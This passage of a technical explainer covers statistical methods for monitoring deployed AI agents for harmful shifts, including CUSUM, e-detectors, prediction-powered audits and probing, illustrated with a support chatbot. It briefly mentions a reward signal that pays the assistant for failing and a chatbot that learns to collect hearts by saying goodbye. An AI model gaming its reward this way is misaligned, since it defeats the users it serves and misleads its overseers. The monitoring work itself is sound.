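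Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the monitor on a network trained to read clean images of handwritten digits. They set the tolerance at 10 percentage points, fed the network clean or distorted images in batches of 50, and repeated each test 50 times. Shifting the digits was the only distortion that was consistently harmful, although a person might think it the mildest. In a second test, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the monitor tracked how often the set left out the correct label. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest consistently caused harm beyond a tolerance of 5 percentage points. A monitor that looked for any change in the images would have had reason to raise an alarm for every distortion and every level of fog.

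The monitor is slow to detect changes in a long-running agent because it averages over the whole period since deployment. Suppose the company's threshold U₀ + ε is 17.5%, and it has already audited 1,000 chats with an error rate of 10% when the redesign happens. The overall average won't reach 17.5% until about 455 audits later, and the lower bound will take even longer. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every observation and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. Because there are now many tests, the guarantee is about the average time to a false alarm instead of the chance of ever having one.

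A single error rate can also hide changes that cancel each other out. If clicks on unsolved problems rose from 300 to 700 while solved problems without a click fell from 700 to 300, the error rate would stay at 10%. The company should track the two errors separately, especially because clicks on unsolved problems reward the assistant for failing.

### Predicting errors without audits

Audits are expensive, so Amoukou and colleagues replace them with an error estimator, a second model that predicts how wrong the deployed model will be on each case. They train it on labelled data from before deployment. They then choose a cut-off for the predicted error so that at least 80% of the labelled cases above it had high actual errors. In production, they count the cases above the cut-off.

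The lower bound on the share of high-error cases is

L_t = share of new cases flagged − share of old cases flagged wrongly − statistical margins

The version that Amoukou and colleagues found most powerful compares L_t with the sum of the tolerance and an upper bound on the share of old cases that were flagged correctly. The chance of a false alarm stays below the chosen level only if false flags are no more common in production than in the old data. This assumption held in about half of their experiments. When it didn't, the rate of false flags was often less than one percentage point higher in production.

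Amoukou and colleagues' method worked well on artificial shifts. They removed groups of cases from a model's training data and brought them back in production. They trained the error estimator on separate data that still included these groups, so it could learn where the model was weak. The method caught 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The 83% and 67% refer to different sets of shifts, because the researchers counted a shift as harmful for each method if that method would have raised an alarm using the true errors.

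The method caught fewer of the natural changes. Amoukou and colleagues trained income predictors on census data from each US state in 2014 and applied them to the other states and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018. Although this is the kind of data the method is meant for, it caught only 48% of harmful shifts, with under 2% false alarms. Averaging the predicted errors caught 1%.

The redesign would defeat it completely if the company logged only clicks. An estimator trained on earlier audits would have learned that a click is wrong in 4.5% of cases and a missing click in 20.6%. After the redesign, it would apply these percentages to 6,603 clicks and 3,397 missing clicks:

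(6,603 × 4.5% + 3,397 × 20.6%) / 10,000 = 10.0%

The real error rate is 34%. The estimator's output depends only on X and R, so its average prediction stays the same if their distribution does. This doesn't contradict the theorem about false alarms, which doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect a harmful change. A company that replaces audits with an estimator therefore assumes that errors will increase where the estimator has learned to predict them.

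### Using a few audits to correct the predictions

Prediction-powered monitoring keeps some audits and uses them to correct the estimator. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the current error rate as

(η/N) Σ predicted error + (1/n) Σ [actual error − η × predicted error]

The first sum runs over N unaudited chats and the second over n audited ones. η is the weight given to the predictions, and setting it to 0 leaves only the audits. If the audited and unaudited chats come from the same traffic, the predicted errors cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the predictor is.

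Suppose the company audits 200 random chats after the redesign and sets η to 1. It should find about 68 errors, but the old estimator predicts only 20. The correction is 48/200, or 24 percentage points. Adding that to the estimator's average of 10% gives 34%, the true rate.

Zhang and colleagues put this estimate into Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule, with bounds that account for the estimate's uncertainty. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level, regardless of how good the predictor is. Their monitor needs labels, but it can detect a change of meaning even when P(X, R) stays the same.

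The gain over using audits alone was modest in their experiments. In one, they gradually added noise to photographs, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the one with labels alone at about step 800, while a monitor without labels never did. In another, a small language model began to receive questions that were too hard for it. Its error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the same two monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530, respectively. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a company that wanted a lower chance would have to wait longer for an alarm.

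Better predictors gave earlier alarms. On the language-model task, using the version that adjusts η to past data so that a poor predictor gets less weight, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest predictor and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. A poor predictor can even delay the alarm, because the estimate can range from −η to 1 + η instead of from 0 to 1, which loosens the bounds. In the redesign example, the old estimator reduces the variance of the error rate from audits by only about 8%, which may not be enough to make up for the looser bounds.

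### Which chats to audit

The correction works only if the audited chats are a random sample of current traffic. Complaints are not a random sample, because they come from customers who noticed a problem and chose to report it. If the company audited only complaints, it could mistake a change in who complains for a change in the service. It should instead draw chats at random every day and give each one a known, nonzero chance of selection, including chats in rare languages and chats that the customer abandoned. Even then, the audits can't cover replies that the assistant never gives.

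The sample also has to include chats without a click. Suppose the company moves the button to a less visible place and every kind of customer clicks half as often, so that clicks follow 45% of solved chats and 5% of unsolved ones. Of the 3,300 clicked chats, 3,150 are solved, which is still 95.5%, so audits of clicked chats would find nothing wrong. But the company would see on its dashboard that the click rate had halved, and might conclude that the assistant had become much worse. Auditing the unclicked chats too would show that 57% of them were solved, up from 21%, and that the overall solve rate was still 70%. It would also show that the assistant now goes unrewarded for 3,850 solved problems a day, up from 700.

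A simple random sample of 200 chats from before the redesign would contain about 132 with a click and 68 without. The company could instead audit 100 of each to learn more about the unclicked chats, but it would then have to weight the results by each group's share of traffic. If 95 of the clicked chats and 21 of the unclicked ones were solved, the unweighted solve rate would be 58%. The correct estimate is 0.66 × 95% + 0.34 × 21%, or about 70%. The company would also need to weight the results if it deliberately audited more chats about refunds or from a new policy version.

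Auditors should not know whether the customer clicked, since a click may persuade them that a doubtful answer worked. They also need to check directly whether the problem was solved. A reviewer who reads only the transcript of a refund chat sees a polite request, a confirmation and a satisfied customer, and will mark the problem as solved even if the payment failed. Even careful reading cannot reveal a fault that leaves the transcript unchanged. For these chats, the audit has to include the payment record or a call to the customer to ask if the money arrived.

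## Setting a detector and its alarm threshold

Suppose the company audits 20 clicked chats a day. Before the redesign, 1 in 22 is unsolved, and afterwards 5 in 22 are. Comparing a thousand audits from each period would reveal the difference, but collecting a thousand takes 50 days. The company needs a rule that raises an alarm within a few days of a change and rarely raises one when nothing has changed.

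### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

The company might run an ordinary significance test on each day's audits, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and the first comes after 20 days on average.

Testing every morning on all the audits since deployment only delays a false alarm, because a standard test repeated indefinitely on growing data will eventually reject a true hypothesis. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) gives an old name for this practice, "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

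Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the problem in a common monitoring setup, where a language model scores a product's outputs and an ordinary test repeatedly compares the model's recent scores with human ones. With a 5% error rate per test, this setup raised an alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

A monitor that runs continuously needs a threshold set for the whole run. The monitor's average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and its detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. False alarms come at roughly random times, so a monitor with an average run length of 500 days still has about a 6% chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days.

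### CUSUM

CUSUM (cumulative sum) carries evidence over from one audit to the next. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive it from f₀(x), the probability of result x before the change, and f₁(x), its probability afterwards.

1. Each audit contributes z = ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)), its log likelihood ratio. An unsolved chat contributes ln(5/1), or +1.609, and a solved one contributes ln(17/21), or −0.211.
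2. If the change happened just before audit k, the evidence for it at audit t is the sum of z from k to t.
3. The company doesn't know k, so it takes the largest of these sums, or zero if they are all negative.
4. The next audit adds the same z to every sum, so the company can update the largest one without storing old audits:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + z_t)

W starts at zero, and the company raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold b.

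The threshold limits false alarms because the average of f₁/f₀ is 1 while nothing has changed. In this example, the average is (1/22) × 5 + (21/22) × (17/21) = 1. If a gambler starts with one dollar when W is zero and multiplies it by f₁/f₀ at every audit, the gambler's expected wealth stays at one dollar. The wealth itself can't go below zero, so the chance that it ever reaches e^b dollars is at most e^−b. Each attempt to reach b starts with W at zero and ends when W reaches b or falls back to zero. It takes at least e^b attempts on average to reach b, and each attempt uses at least one audit, so the average run length is at least e^b audits. With b = ln 10,000, or 9.21, the company can expect at least 10,000 audits, or 500 days, before a false alarm.

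The delay depends on how fast W rises after the change. The average of z is then the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily the new results can be told apart from the old:

D(f₁‖f₀) = Σ f₁(x) ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x))

For clicked chats, D is (5/22) × 1.609 − (17/22) × 0.211, or 0.2025 nats per audit (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). W has to climb 9.21, so the delay is about b/D = 9.21/0.2025, or 46 audits, which takes 2.3 days at 20 audits a day. Wang and Xie explain that when the average run length is large, no detector with the same average run length can have a substantially shorter delay. Stronger protection against false alarms adds little delay, since a run length ten times as long requires only ln 10 / 0.2025, or about 11, more audits.

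The same formula shows which audits are most informative:

| Audits | Before | After | Nats per audit | Delay at b = 9.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked chats, share unsolved | 1/22 | 5/22 | 0.2025 | 46 |
| Unclicked chats, share solved | 7/34 | 19/34 | 0.299 | 31 |
| Random sample of all chats | – | – | 0.235 | 39 |
| Clicked chats, auditor errs 5% of the time | 9.1% | 25.5% | 0.114 | 81 |
| Clicked chats, a smaller change | 1/22 | 2/22 | 0.0187 | 494 |

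Auditing unclicked chats detects the redesign about a third sooner, although the assistant earns no reward for them. Auditors' mistakes lengthen the delay. If an auditor misjudges 5% of solved chats and 5% of unsolved ones, the share that look unsolved rises from 9.1% to 25.5% when the redesign happens, instead of from 4.5% to 22.7%. The delay then increases from 46 audits to 81, or about four days, even if the company knows the error rate and adjusts f₀ and f₁ for it.

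For a jump as large as the one from the redesign, a Shewhart chart, which tests each batch of results separately, is simpler and works about as well. If the company raised an alarm whenever at least 5 of a day's 20 audits were unsolved, it would get a false alarm about once every 590 days and catch the redesign in about two days. But if the unsolved share only doubled, to 2/22, this rule would take about 33 days to catch the change because it ignores results from earlier days. A CUSUM designed for the smaller change would take about 25 days.

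### Changes of unknown size or date

The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure uses the same likelihood ratios as CUSUM, but adds up the evidence for all possible change points instead of keeping only the largest:

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × f₁(x_t) / f₀(x_t)

The 1 represents a new gambler who starts with one dollar at each audit. While nothing has changed, the gamblers' total wealth R therefore grows by one dollar per audit on average. If the alarm sounds when R reaches 10,000, a false alarm takes at least 10,000 audits on average. According to Wang and Xie, CUSUM minimises the worst-case delay, while Shiryaev-Roberts is optimal when delays count across all possible change times. The company would notice little difference between the two, but the argument about total wealth also works for detectors that need no likelihoods.

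Both procedures require the company to choose f₁ in advance. The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) instead estimates it from the data. For every possible change point k, it finds the value θ that best explains the results since then:

G_t = max over k and θ of Σ ln(f(x_i, θ) / f₀(x_i)), summed from i = k to t

For yes-or-no audits, the best θ is the share of unsolved chats since k. If 12 of the last 50 chats were unsolved, the evidence for a change 50 audits ago is 50 × D(24% ‖ 4.5%), or 11.3. For normally distributed numerical ratings with an old mean μ₀ and a known standard deviation σ, the evidence from the last n ratings is n(x̄ − μ₀)² / 2σ², where x̄ is their average.

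GLR can detect a change of any size, but because it tests for many possible changes, noise is more likely to trigger it, and a threshold of ln 10,000 no longer guarantees an average run length of 10,000. It also has to store past results and search them again at every step. Keeping only a window of recent results limits the storage and computation, but Wang and Xie show that the window must be at least as long as the logarithm of the average run length divided by the divergence of the smallest change worth detecting. To detect a doubling of the unsolved share, the company needs the last 494 audits. Searching that many is easy at 20 audits a day, but a monitor of millions of clicks may need adaptive CUSUM, which takes less computation because it estimates f₁ from recent results and applies that estimate to the next one.

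Bayesian online change-point detection calculates a probability for every possible date of the last change. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) uses a version with many forecasters, each of which learns only from data after its own start date. If each audited chat is either solved or unsolved, a forecaster with c unsolved chats in n audits predicts that the next one will be unsolved with probability (c + 1)/(n + 2). A forecaster with 45 unsolved chats in 1,000 audits predicts 4.6%, while one that started 30 audits ago and has 7 unsolved chats predicts 25%. The newer forecaster gains weight whenever a chat is unsolved. When a newer forecaster outweighs the one that began at the last restart, the method declares a change and restarts.

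This method works without knowing the old rate or the new one, and the start date of the winning forecaster suggests which data the agent should discard. However, Alami and colleagues assume that the timing and size of a change do not depend on the agent's earlier behaviour. This assumption holds for a redesign by another department, but not for a chatbot that learns to collect hearts by saying goodbye, because the chatbot's own training causes the change.

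### Detectors without a probability model

Not every audit gives a yes-or-no answer. Suppose auditors score how much of a problem remains on a scale from 0 to 1. The company may know the usual average but have no good formula for the whole distribution. An e-detector, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, introduced for such cases, is a running score M that is never negative and satisfies

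E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping rule τ as long as nothing has changed. If the company stops when M reaches 1/α, the left side is at least 1/α, so the average run length on the right side must be too.

One way to build such a score is to start a new gambler with one dollar before each audit. All the gamblers bet that the audit score X will exceed the old mean μ₀, and each audit multiplies their wealth by

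1 + λ(X − μ₀)

The company chooses the bet size, λ, before it sees X, and keeps it small enough that no gambler's wealth can become negative. If the mean hasn't risen, the bets don't make money on average. The gamblers' total wealth gives a Shiryaev-Roberts-type detector, and the largest individual wealth gives a CUSUM-type detector.

For yes-or-no audits with μ₀ = 1/22 and λ = 4.19, an unsolved chat multiplies wealth by 5 and a solved one by 0.81. These are the likelihood ratios in the earlier CUSUM, so its false-alarm guarantee holds as long as each chat, given all earlier audits, has at most a 1/22 chance of being unsolved. The audits don't have to be independent, and the chats don't have to be identical. The estimate of 46 audits needs stronger assumptions about what happens after the change. Shin and colleagues also allow the date of the change to depend on past data, so the guarantee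 covers agents that cause the change themselves.

Shin and colleagues applied their method to the point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games from 2010 to 2018, assuming only that no difference would exceed 80 points. The old mean was at most −1, and they wanted to detect a rise above +1. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the team's first after LeBron James returned. When a correct model of the data is available, a detector designed for that model can be faster than one that assumes so little.

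### When the old failure rate is uncertain

All the numbers so far depend on the company knowing the old unsolved share. If the company believes the share is 1/22 when it is really 2/22, the CUSUM's average run length falls to about 1,000 audits, or seven weeks. The company could easily make this mistake after a short trial, since an estimate from 100 audits has a standard error of about two percentage points.

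Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, address the case where both the old and new distributions are unknown. Earlier e-detectors divide the possible distributions in advance into those before a change and those after it. The new method, from July 2026, needs no such division and can detect a change in either direction. It works as follows:

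1. Pick a candidate value, such as an unsolved share of 6%, and suppose that it has been constant since the beginning.
2. Run a Shiryaev-Roberts detector against that candidate, with a new gambler at every audit.
3. Repeat this for every possible value and take the smallest total wealth.
4. Raise an alarm when this smallest total reaches A.

An alarm then means the data contradict every constant share. When nothing has changed, the true share is among the candidates, so the smallest total can't exceed the total for the true share. The average run length is therefore at least A, and the chance of a false alarm within the first m audits is at most m/A. With A = 10,000, that is at most 5% in the first 500 audits. Saha and Ramdas also give a version that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it takes longer to detect changes that come late.

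The method can't detect a change that comes before it has learned the old rate. If the redesign happened on the first day, a constant share of 5/22 would explain all the data. With 200 audits before the change, the evidence against the best constant share would take about 75 more audits to reach 9.21 nats. With 2,000 before the change, it would take about 48, close to the 46 needed if the old rate were known. These averages leave out the extra evidence needed because the method searches over candidates. Computation also grows, since each past audit adds a gambler that the detector must update, but this hardly matters at 20 audits a day.

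*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the baseline from a calibration set, a sample collected before monitoring. At each step, the detector uses past observations to choose a feature that seems to have changed, then bets that the next observation will have more of it than the calibration set does. On three sets of text and image data, including some from a system that writes clinical notes, adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm level.

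Zhou and colleagues prove their guarantee only in the limit of a very large calibration set, though they found that 30 examples controlled false alarms well in practice. Thirty would be too few for a rare event like an unsolved chat with a click, because a sample that size has a 25% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the baseline would be zero, so every later failure would count as evidence of a change and no success would count against it. The detector would then raise a false alarm within a few hundred audits.

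### Dependent and late results

An agent's rewards within one episode, such as a single game or conversation, are often correlated. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks, froze them, and then changed the environment. In HalfCheetah, where a two-dimensional cheetah has to run as fast as possible, rewards remained correlated over hundreds of time steps. Their main test calculates a weighted sum of the rewards:

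s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

Here X is the list of rewards, Σ is their covariance matrix, and 1 is a list of ones. The formula gives less weight to the noisiest steps, which matters in Pendulum, a balancing task where reward variance differs between steps by up to five orders of magnitude.

Greenberg and Mannor raised the penalty for using force in each task. Their tests detected every such change, usually within a few episodes. A test of the plain average did very poorly, and in Pendulum it detected nothing even when the penalty was three times its original level. But the main test failed when a longer pole in Pendulum lowered most rewards and slightly raised the ones it weighted heavily. A combination of three tests, including the plain average, was robust in all the scenarios.

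To set the threshold, Greenberg and Mannor drew whole episodes at random from a reference set and joined them into artificial histories that contained no change. They ran the full monitoring procedure on each history and chose the threshold that raised an alarm in 5% of them. On new data, the false-alarm rate was close to 5% for every 30 episodes in Pendulum and the third task, Humanoid, and for every 50 in HalfCheetah. They used 3,000 to 10,000 reference episodes, though 300 gave reasonable results in HalfCheetah.

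The support company can do the same with whole days of audits, so that chats from the same billing outage stay together. Drawing individual chats would spread an outage over many days and make the threshold look safer than it is. The method also assumes that the agent's policy is fixed. If the assistant is still learning, old reference days gradually become unrepresentative, so the company needs recent ones from a period it has checked.

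Audit results can also arrive late. If it takes a week to confirm that a refund arrived, the delay after the redesign becomes more than nine days. Late results can also cause false alarms. Customers may report a failure within an hour, while an auditor needs the full week to confirm a success, so the newest results will contain too many failures. The company should wait a fixed time before counting any audit, then enter the results in the order the chats took place.

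### Slow and local changes

Suppose the share of clicked chats that are unsolved rises by 0.0005 a day. In a year that adds up to 0.18, about as much as the redesign. If the company compares each day with the average of the previous 30 days, the baseline rises too and stays about 15 days behind, so the measured difference stays at 15 × 0.0005, or 0.0075. Near the original failure rate, a difference that small gives about 0.00065 nats per audit, so reaching the threshold would take about 14,000 audits, or almost two years.

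A fixed baseline preserves the full difference, but a CUSUM designed for a jump to 5/22 is still slow to detect it. Its average increment stays negative until the unsolved share passes 11.6%, which takes 141 days, although chance fluctuations may trigger an alarm earlier. A second CUSUM, designed for a jump to 2/22, starts to rise on average after about 41 days. Greenberg and Mannor found a similar benefit from running a short and a long window together. In HalfCheetah, the short window quickly detected a 30% rise in the penalty, but detecting a 10% rise required the long window.

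A baseline that never changes can cause a permanent alarm, though, as in the loan study. The company should update its baseline, but only after someone has found out why the old one no longer fits. It should also keep the original for comparison.

Slow changes may also be confined to one topic. In one of Li's simulations, separate detectors for each topic caught a fall in quality in a single topic. A detector on the pooled scores missed it, whether it had expert scores for 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. Running more detectors creates more chances for false alarms, so with 20 of them each threshold has to rise by ln 20, or 3.0. For a change as large as the redesign, the higher threshold requires about 15 extra audits in the affected topic. The bigger drawback is that each topic receives only a fraction of the daily audits.

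### A test on learning agents

Audits are too slow or expensive for some agents, so their operators may have only the reward to watch. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this case in a simulated game with two agents. A speaker sees the goal's colour and sends a message, and a listener has to move to the landmark of that colour. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the listener's distance from the goal.

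The agents trained for 40,000 episodes, with a change at episode 20,000. In one scenario, the reward function changed so that the agents had to reach the landmark farthest from the original goal. In the other, only the landmarks' colours changed. The full detection method averages the reward over the last eight episodes, measures how abruptly that average changes, and tests whether the latest ten values differ from earlier ones. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva compared it with applying the same test to the moving average alone and to the raw rewards. They ran each scenario three times.

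| Scenario and method | Mean delay, in episodes | Alarms before the change | Alarms after the first detection | Runs with a detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward change, full method | 250.7 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Reward change, moving average | 103.7 | 298.3 | 286.3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reward change, raw rewards | 18,424 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Colour change, full method | 261.7 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 3 of 3 |
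| Colour change, moving average | 52.0 | 300.3 | 295.7 | 3 of 3 |
| Colour change, raw rewards | 4,178 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 of 3 |

The test had the shortest delays on the moving average, but these are weak evidence that it detected the changes quickly. It raised about 300 alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change, or one every 67 episodes, so an alarm would probably have followed soon after episode 20,000 even without a change. Most of these alarms probably come from dependence between neighbouring averages, which share seven of their eight episodes. This makes a run of ten similar values look like stronger evidence than it is. On the raw rewards, the same test raised almost no false alarms but missed four of the six changes.

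The full method raised an alarm only about once every 1,900 episodes before the reward change, so the mean delay of 251 episodes probably reflects a real response to the change. Individual delays varied widely, however, with a standard deviation of 196 episodes. The method is also sensitive to its settings. In the colour scenario, one change to a smoothing parameter cut the delay to 142 episodes but raised the number of early alarms from 8 to 44, while a change in the other direction led to no detections.

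### Rehearsing the detector with injected shifts

Before relying on a detector, the company should insert a known change into old logs and see what happens. It needs audited chats from a stable period, both with and without clicks. To imitate the redesign, it can:

1. build an artificial history by drawing whole days at random, and choose a date for the change
2. after that date, remove the click from a random 19% of the solved chats that had one
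3. add a click to a random 44% of the unsolved chats that had none
4. draw the daily audits again, since different chats now have clicks, and release each result only when it would really have arrived
5. run the complete monitoring system and record whether and when it raises an alarm.

The rehearsal keeps the click rate at about 66%, as in the real redesign, so it also shows whether the company has been relying on its dashboard. The company should repeat the rehearsal with smaller, slower and single-topic changes, and with changes the detector should ignore, such as more billing questions. It can measure the average run length by running the detector on histories without any change.

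These unchanged histories may show that the threshold is stricter than necessary. Because e^b is only a lower bound, the CUSUM with b = 9.21 would run for about 150,000 audits before a false alarm, according to Wang and Xie's finer approximation. A threshold of about 6.5 would be enough for 10,000 audits and would cut the detection delay from 46 audits to about 32. If outages make failures cluster, the histories may instead show that the threshold is too low.

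Real changes, when available, are better for testing a detector than invented ones. Li took a fixed set of items with human labels and switched the model that scored them to a different version partway through the stream. A betting detector detected the switch in all 60 runs. A Page-Hinkley detector, a relative of CUSUM, caught it only 8% of the time, but testing on unchanged data alone would not have revealed this weakness because its false alarms stayed within the limit.

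More rehearsals also give a better estimate of how often a detector misses a change. If it catches the change in 60 out of 60 runs, its true miss rate is probably below 5%. If it catches three out of three, as in the game with two agents, its miss rate could plausibly be as high as 63%.

The auditors need testing too, because changing labels in a log doesn't show whether people notice failures. The company can mix chats with known outcomes into their normal work, including refunds that never arrived, and use the auditors' error rate to correct the expected delay. It should also inject a change into a reply that the assistant no longer gives. That reply produces no new chats to audit, so no threshold will trigger an alarm until someone makes the assistant give it again.

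## Probing for changes the agent's own behaviour hides

A well-trained agent rarely takes actions that it expects to bring lower reward, so it collects almost no data about them. Suppose the support assistant can either answer a customer itself or hand the chat to a human colleague. Its own answers solve 70% of problems, while handovers solve only 50% because the human team is understaffed and customers give up waiting. The assistant has therefore learned to hand over one chat in 1,000. If the company hires more people and handovers begin to solve 80%, the assistant should hand over far more chats, but it is unlikely to notice the improvement.

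The human colleagues record the outcome of every handover. Detecting this rise with a CUSUM takes about 46 observations, the number it took to detect the redesign. At one handover per 1,000 chats, collecting 46 observations takes 46,000 chats, or 4.6 days. If the assistant handed over one chat in 100, it would take 4,600 chats, or about half a day. A probe is an action that an agent takes to find out whether something has changed, rather than for its expected reward.

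The delay is much longer for replies whose outcome only an audit can establish. If the company audits 20 random chats a day, a reply that the assistant gives once in 1,000 chats turns up in the audits about once every 50 days, and 46 such audits take more than six years. The company therefore has to direct its auditors to the rare replies. Probes that bring the number of these replies above 20 a day are wasted, because the auditors can't check the extra ones.

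### Changes that leave no trace in the log

If the assistant stopped handing over completely, its log would contain nothing about handovers. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, define this case precisely. A trajectory is the record of what an agent observes and does, and π₀ is its current policy. A change is dormant under π₀ when

P(trajectory | old system, π₀) = P(trajectory | changed system, π₀)

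at every moment between the change and the agent's next task. Until then, the agent's ordinary behaviour provides no information about the change. Nguyen and Huynh study dynamics, the way a system responds to actions, and in particular actuators, such as a robot's motors. A weak motor is dormant if the current task never uses its joint, but it can ruin the next task.

The same argument applies to rewards if the trajectory includes them. A monitor that reads only the log can't detect a dormant change, just as it couldn't detect the failed refunds. Detecting the refunds required an audit, but a probe may be enough for a dormant change. If customers would now click more often after a reply that the assistant never gives, the assistant can reveal the change by giving that reply. If the meaning of a click after that reply has changed, the company needs both a probe and an audit.

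Retraining on recent logs doesn't solve the problem. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a store that keeps placing the same order and sells out. It learns that customers bought everything in stock, but not whether they would have bought more. A model that estimates each action separately keeps its old estimate for any action that nobody tries, which Parikh and colleagues call lock-in. They prove that when the neglected action drifts, the loss can grow with the square of time. For example, if the advantage of handovers grew by 0.1 percentage points a day, the company would miss about 4,500 solutions in the first 30 days and 18,000 in the first 60.

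### Probing, recovering and falling back

Nguyen and Huynh propose a procedure for machines that have to prepare for an unknown next task:

1. Before deployment, build a library of short test movements, each of which exercises one actuator. Predict the response of a healthy actuator and of a weakened one.
2. After deployment, run a test movement. Let r be the observed response minus the healthy prediction, and h the weakened prediction minus the healthy one. The score ⟨r, h⟩ / ‖h‖ measures how far the response has moved in the direction of a fault.
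3. Use the score to update the probability that each actuator has changed, then choose the test with the greatest expected reduction in risk per unit of cost.
4. Estimate how much strength the actuator has left, using only results that are more likely with a fault than without one.
5. Run a few more tests where the remaining uncertainty matters most for future tasks, then strengthen the commands to compensate for the weakness.
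6. For each possible task, calculate a lower bound on the return, L = μ − σ√((1 − α)/α), where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation and α is the accepted chance of error. Use the adjusted policy if L is high enough, and a safe fallback policy otherwise.

With α at 10%, the bound is three standard deviations below the mean, so an uncertain prediction leads to the fallback.

Nguyen and Huynh compared the procedure with seven others on six simulated robots. It detected 75% of faults in HalfCheetah, where the next best method detected 33.5%, but only 16.5% in Humanoid, where the best method detected 24%. It achieved the highest return on four of the six robots. Its advantage was large for severe faults, but in two other simulated environments the advantage disappeared for mild faults, whose effects were hard to tell from noise.

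The lower bounds were less dependable. They assume a well-calibrated model in which at most one actuator has changed. For fault strengths missing from the calibration data, the violation rate was 27%, even though the procedure chose the fallback 64% of the time. Dropping the restriction in step 4 cut fallback use to 15% and raised the violation rate to 29%. A company using this approach could make human staff the fallback, but it should check its bounds against real outcomes before trusting them.

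### Forced exploration with one-step decisions

Nguyen and Huynh's method needs a prediction of what each fault looks like. Forced exploration only requires the agent to keep trying a chosen set of actions. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, apply it to bandits, which are problems where the agent makes one choice per round and that choice doesn't affect later rounds. Their method, DAL, wraps around any bandit algorithm designed for a stable world:

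1. Choose a covering set, a small group of actions such that any change worth detecting alters the average reward of at least one of them.
2. Try every action in the covering set once, then let the ordinary algorithm choose for a fixed number of rounds, and repeat.
3. Add the reward from each forced action to a separate history for that context and action.
4. After each addition, test the history for a change in its mean, for example with a GLR.
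5. If the test raises an alarm, reset the algorithm, clear all the histories and start again.

The covering set can be much smaller than the set of actions if the rewards are related. Suppose the assistant has 100 possible replies, and each reply's expected reward is a weighted sum of ten known features, such as length and tone. Probing ten replies with linearly independent feature vectors is enough, because any change in the weights alters the expected reward of at least one of them. If each reply's expected reward can change independently, the company has to probe all 100.

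Because the histories are separate, the ordinary algorithm learns only from its own choices, so its original guarantee still applies between restarts. The separation also gives the detector observations on a known schedule, rather than only when the algorithm favours an action. But DAL tests only the signal, so detecting a change in its meaning would require the company to put audit results into the histories instead of clicks.

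For T rounds, C contexts and a covering set of N actions, the share of forced rounds after k − 1 restarts is

α_k = √(kCN) / (2√T ln² T)

This rate is very low in short runs. With one context, ten covering actions and 50,000 rounds, forced cycles would start about 166,000 rounds apart, so the run would include only one unless the algorithm restarted.

Gerogiannis and colleagues used this schedule, with 50,000 rounds, in most of their simulations. The simulations covered nine kinds of bandit, with either gradual drift or an average of about 9, 76 or 660 abrupt changes per run. DAL outperformed methods designed for changing rewards, including some that were given information about the changes. Its advantage was largest when changes were rare. On nine real datasets, including click logs and clinical-trial records, DAL was the best method or close to it.

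However, in simulations with a finite set of actions, the detector also monitored the rewards from the algorithm's ordinary choices. Forced cycles were rare, so those rewards must have supplied most of the evidence. The results therefore support combining a good learner with a change detector, but they are weak evidence that forced exploration finds hidden changes.

A smaller experiment by Gerogiannis and colleagues tests probing more directly, because its detectors used only the results of probes. It compares a fixed order of probes with a rule that favours actions whose histories already contain evidence of a change. Both methods still probe every action regularly.

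| Rounds | Changes per run | Detected, fixed order | Detected, adaptive order | Mean delay, fixed order | Mean delay, adaptive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 9.3 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 1,624 | 1,030 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.7 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 7,482 | 3,288 |

Even the adaptive order missed about a third of the changes in the shorter runs. The mean delays include only detected changes, so they make both methods look faster than they are. Faster detection didn't always increase the reward. The total loss was about the same for both orders in the shorter runs, but 13% lower with the adaptive order in the longer runs.

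### Forced exploration over several steps

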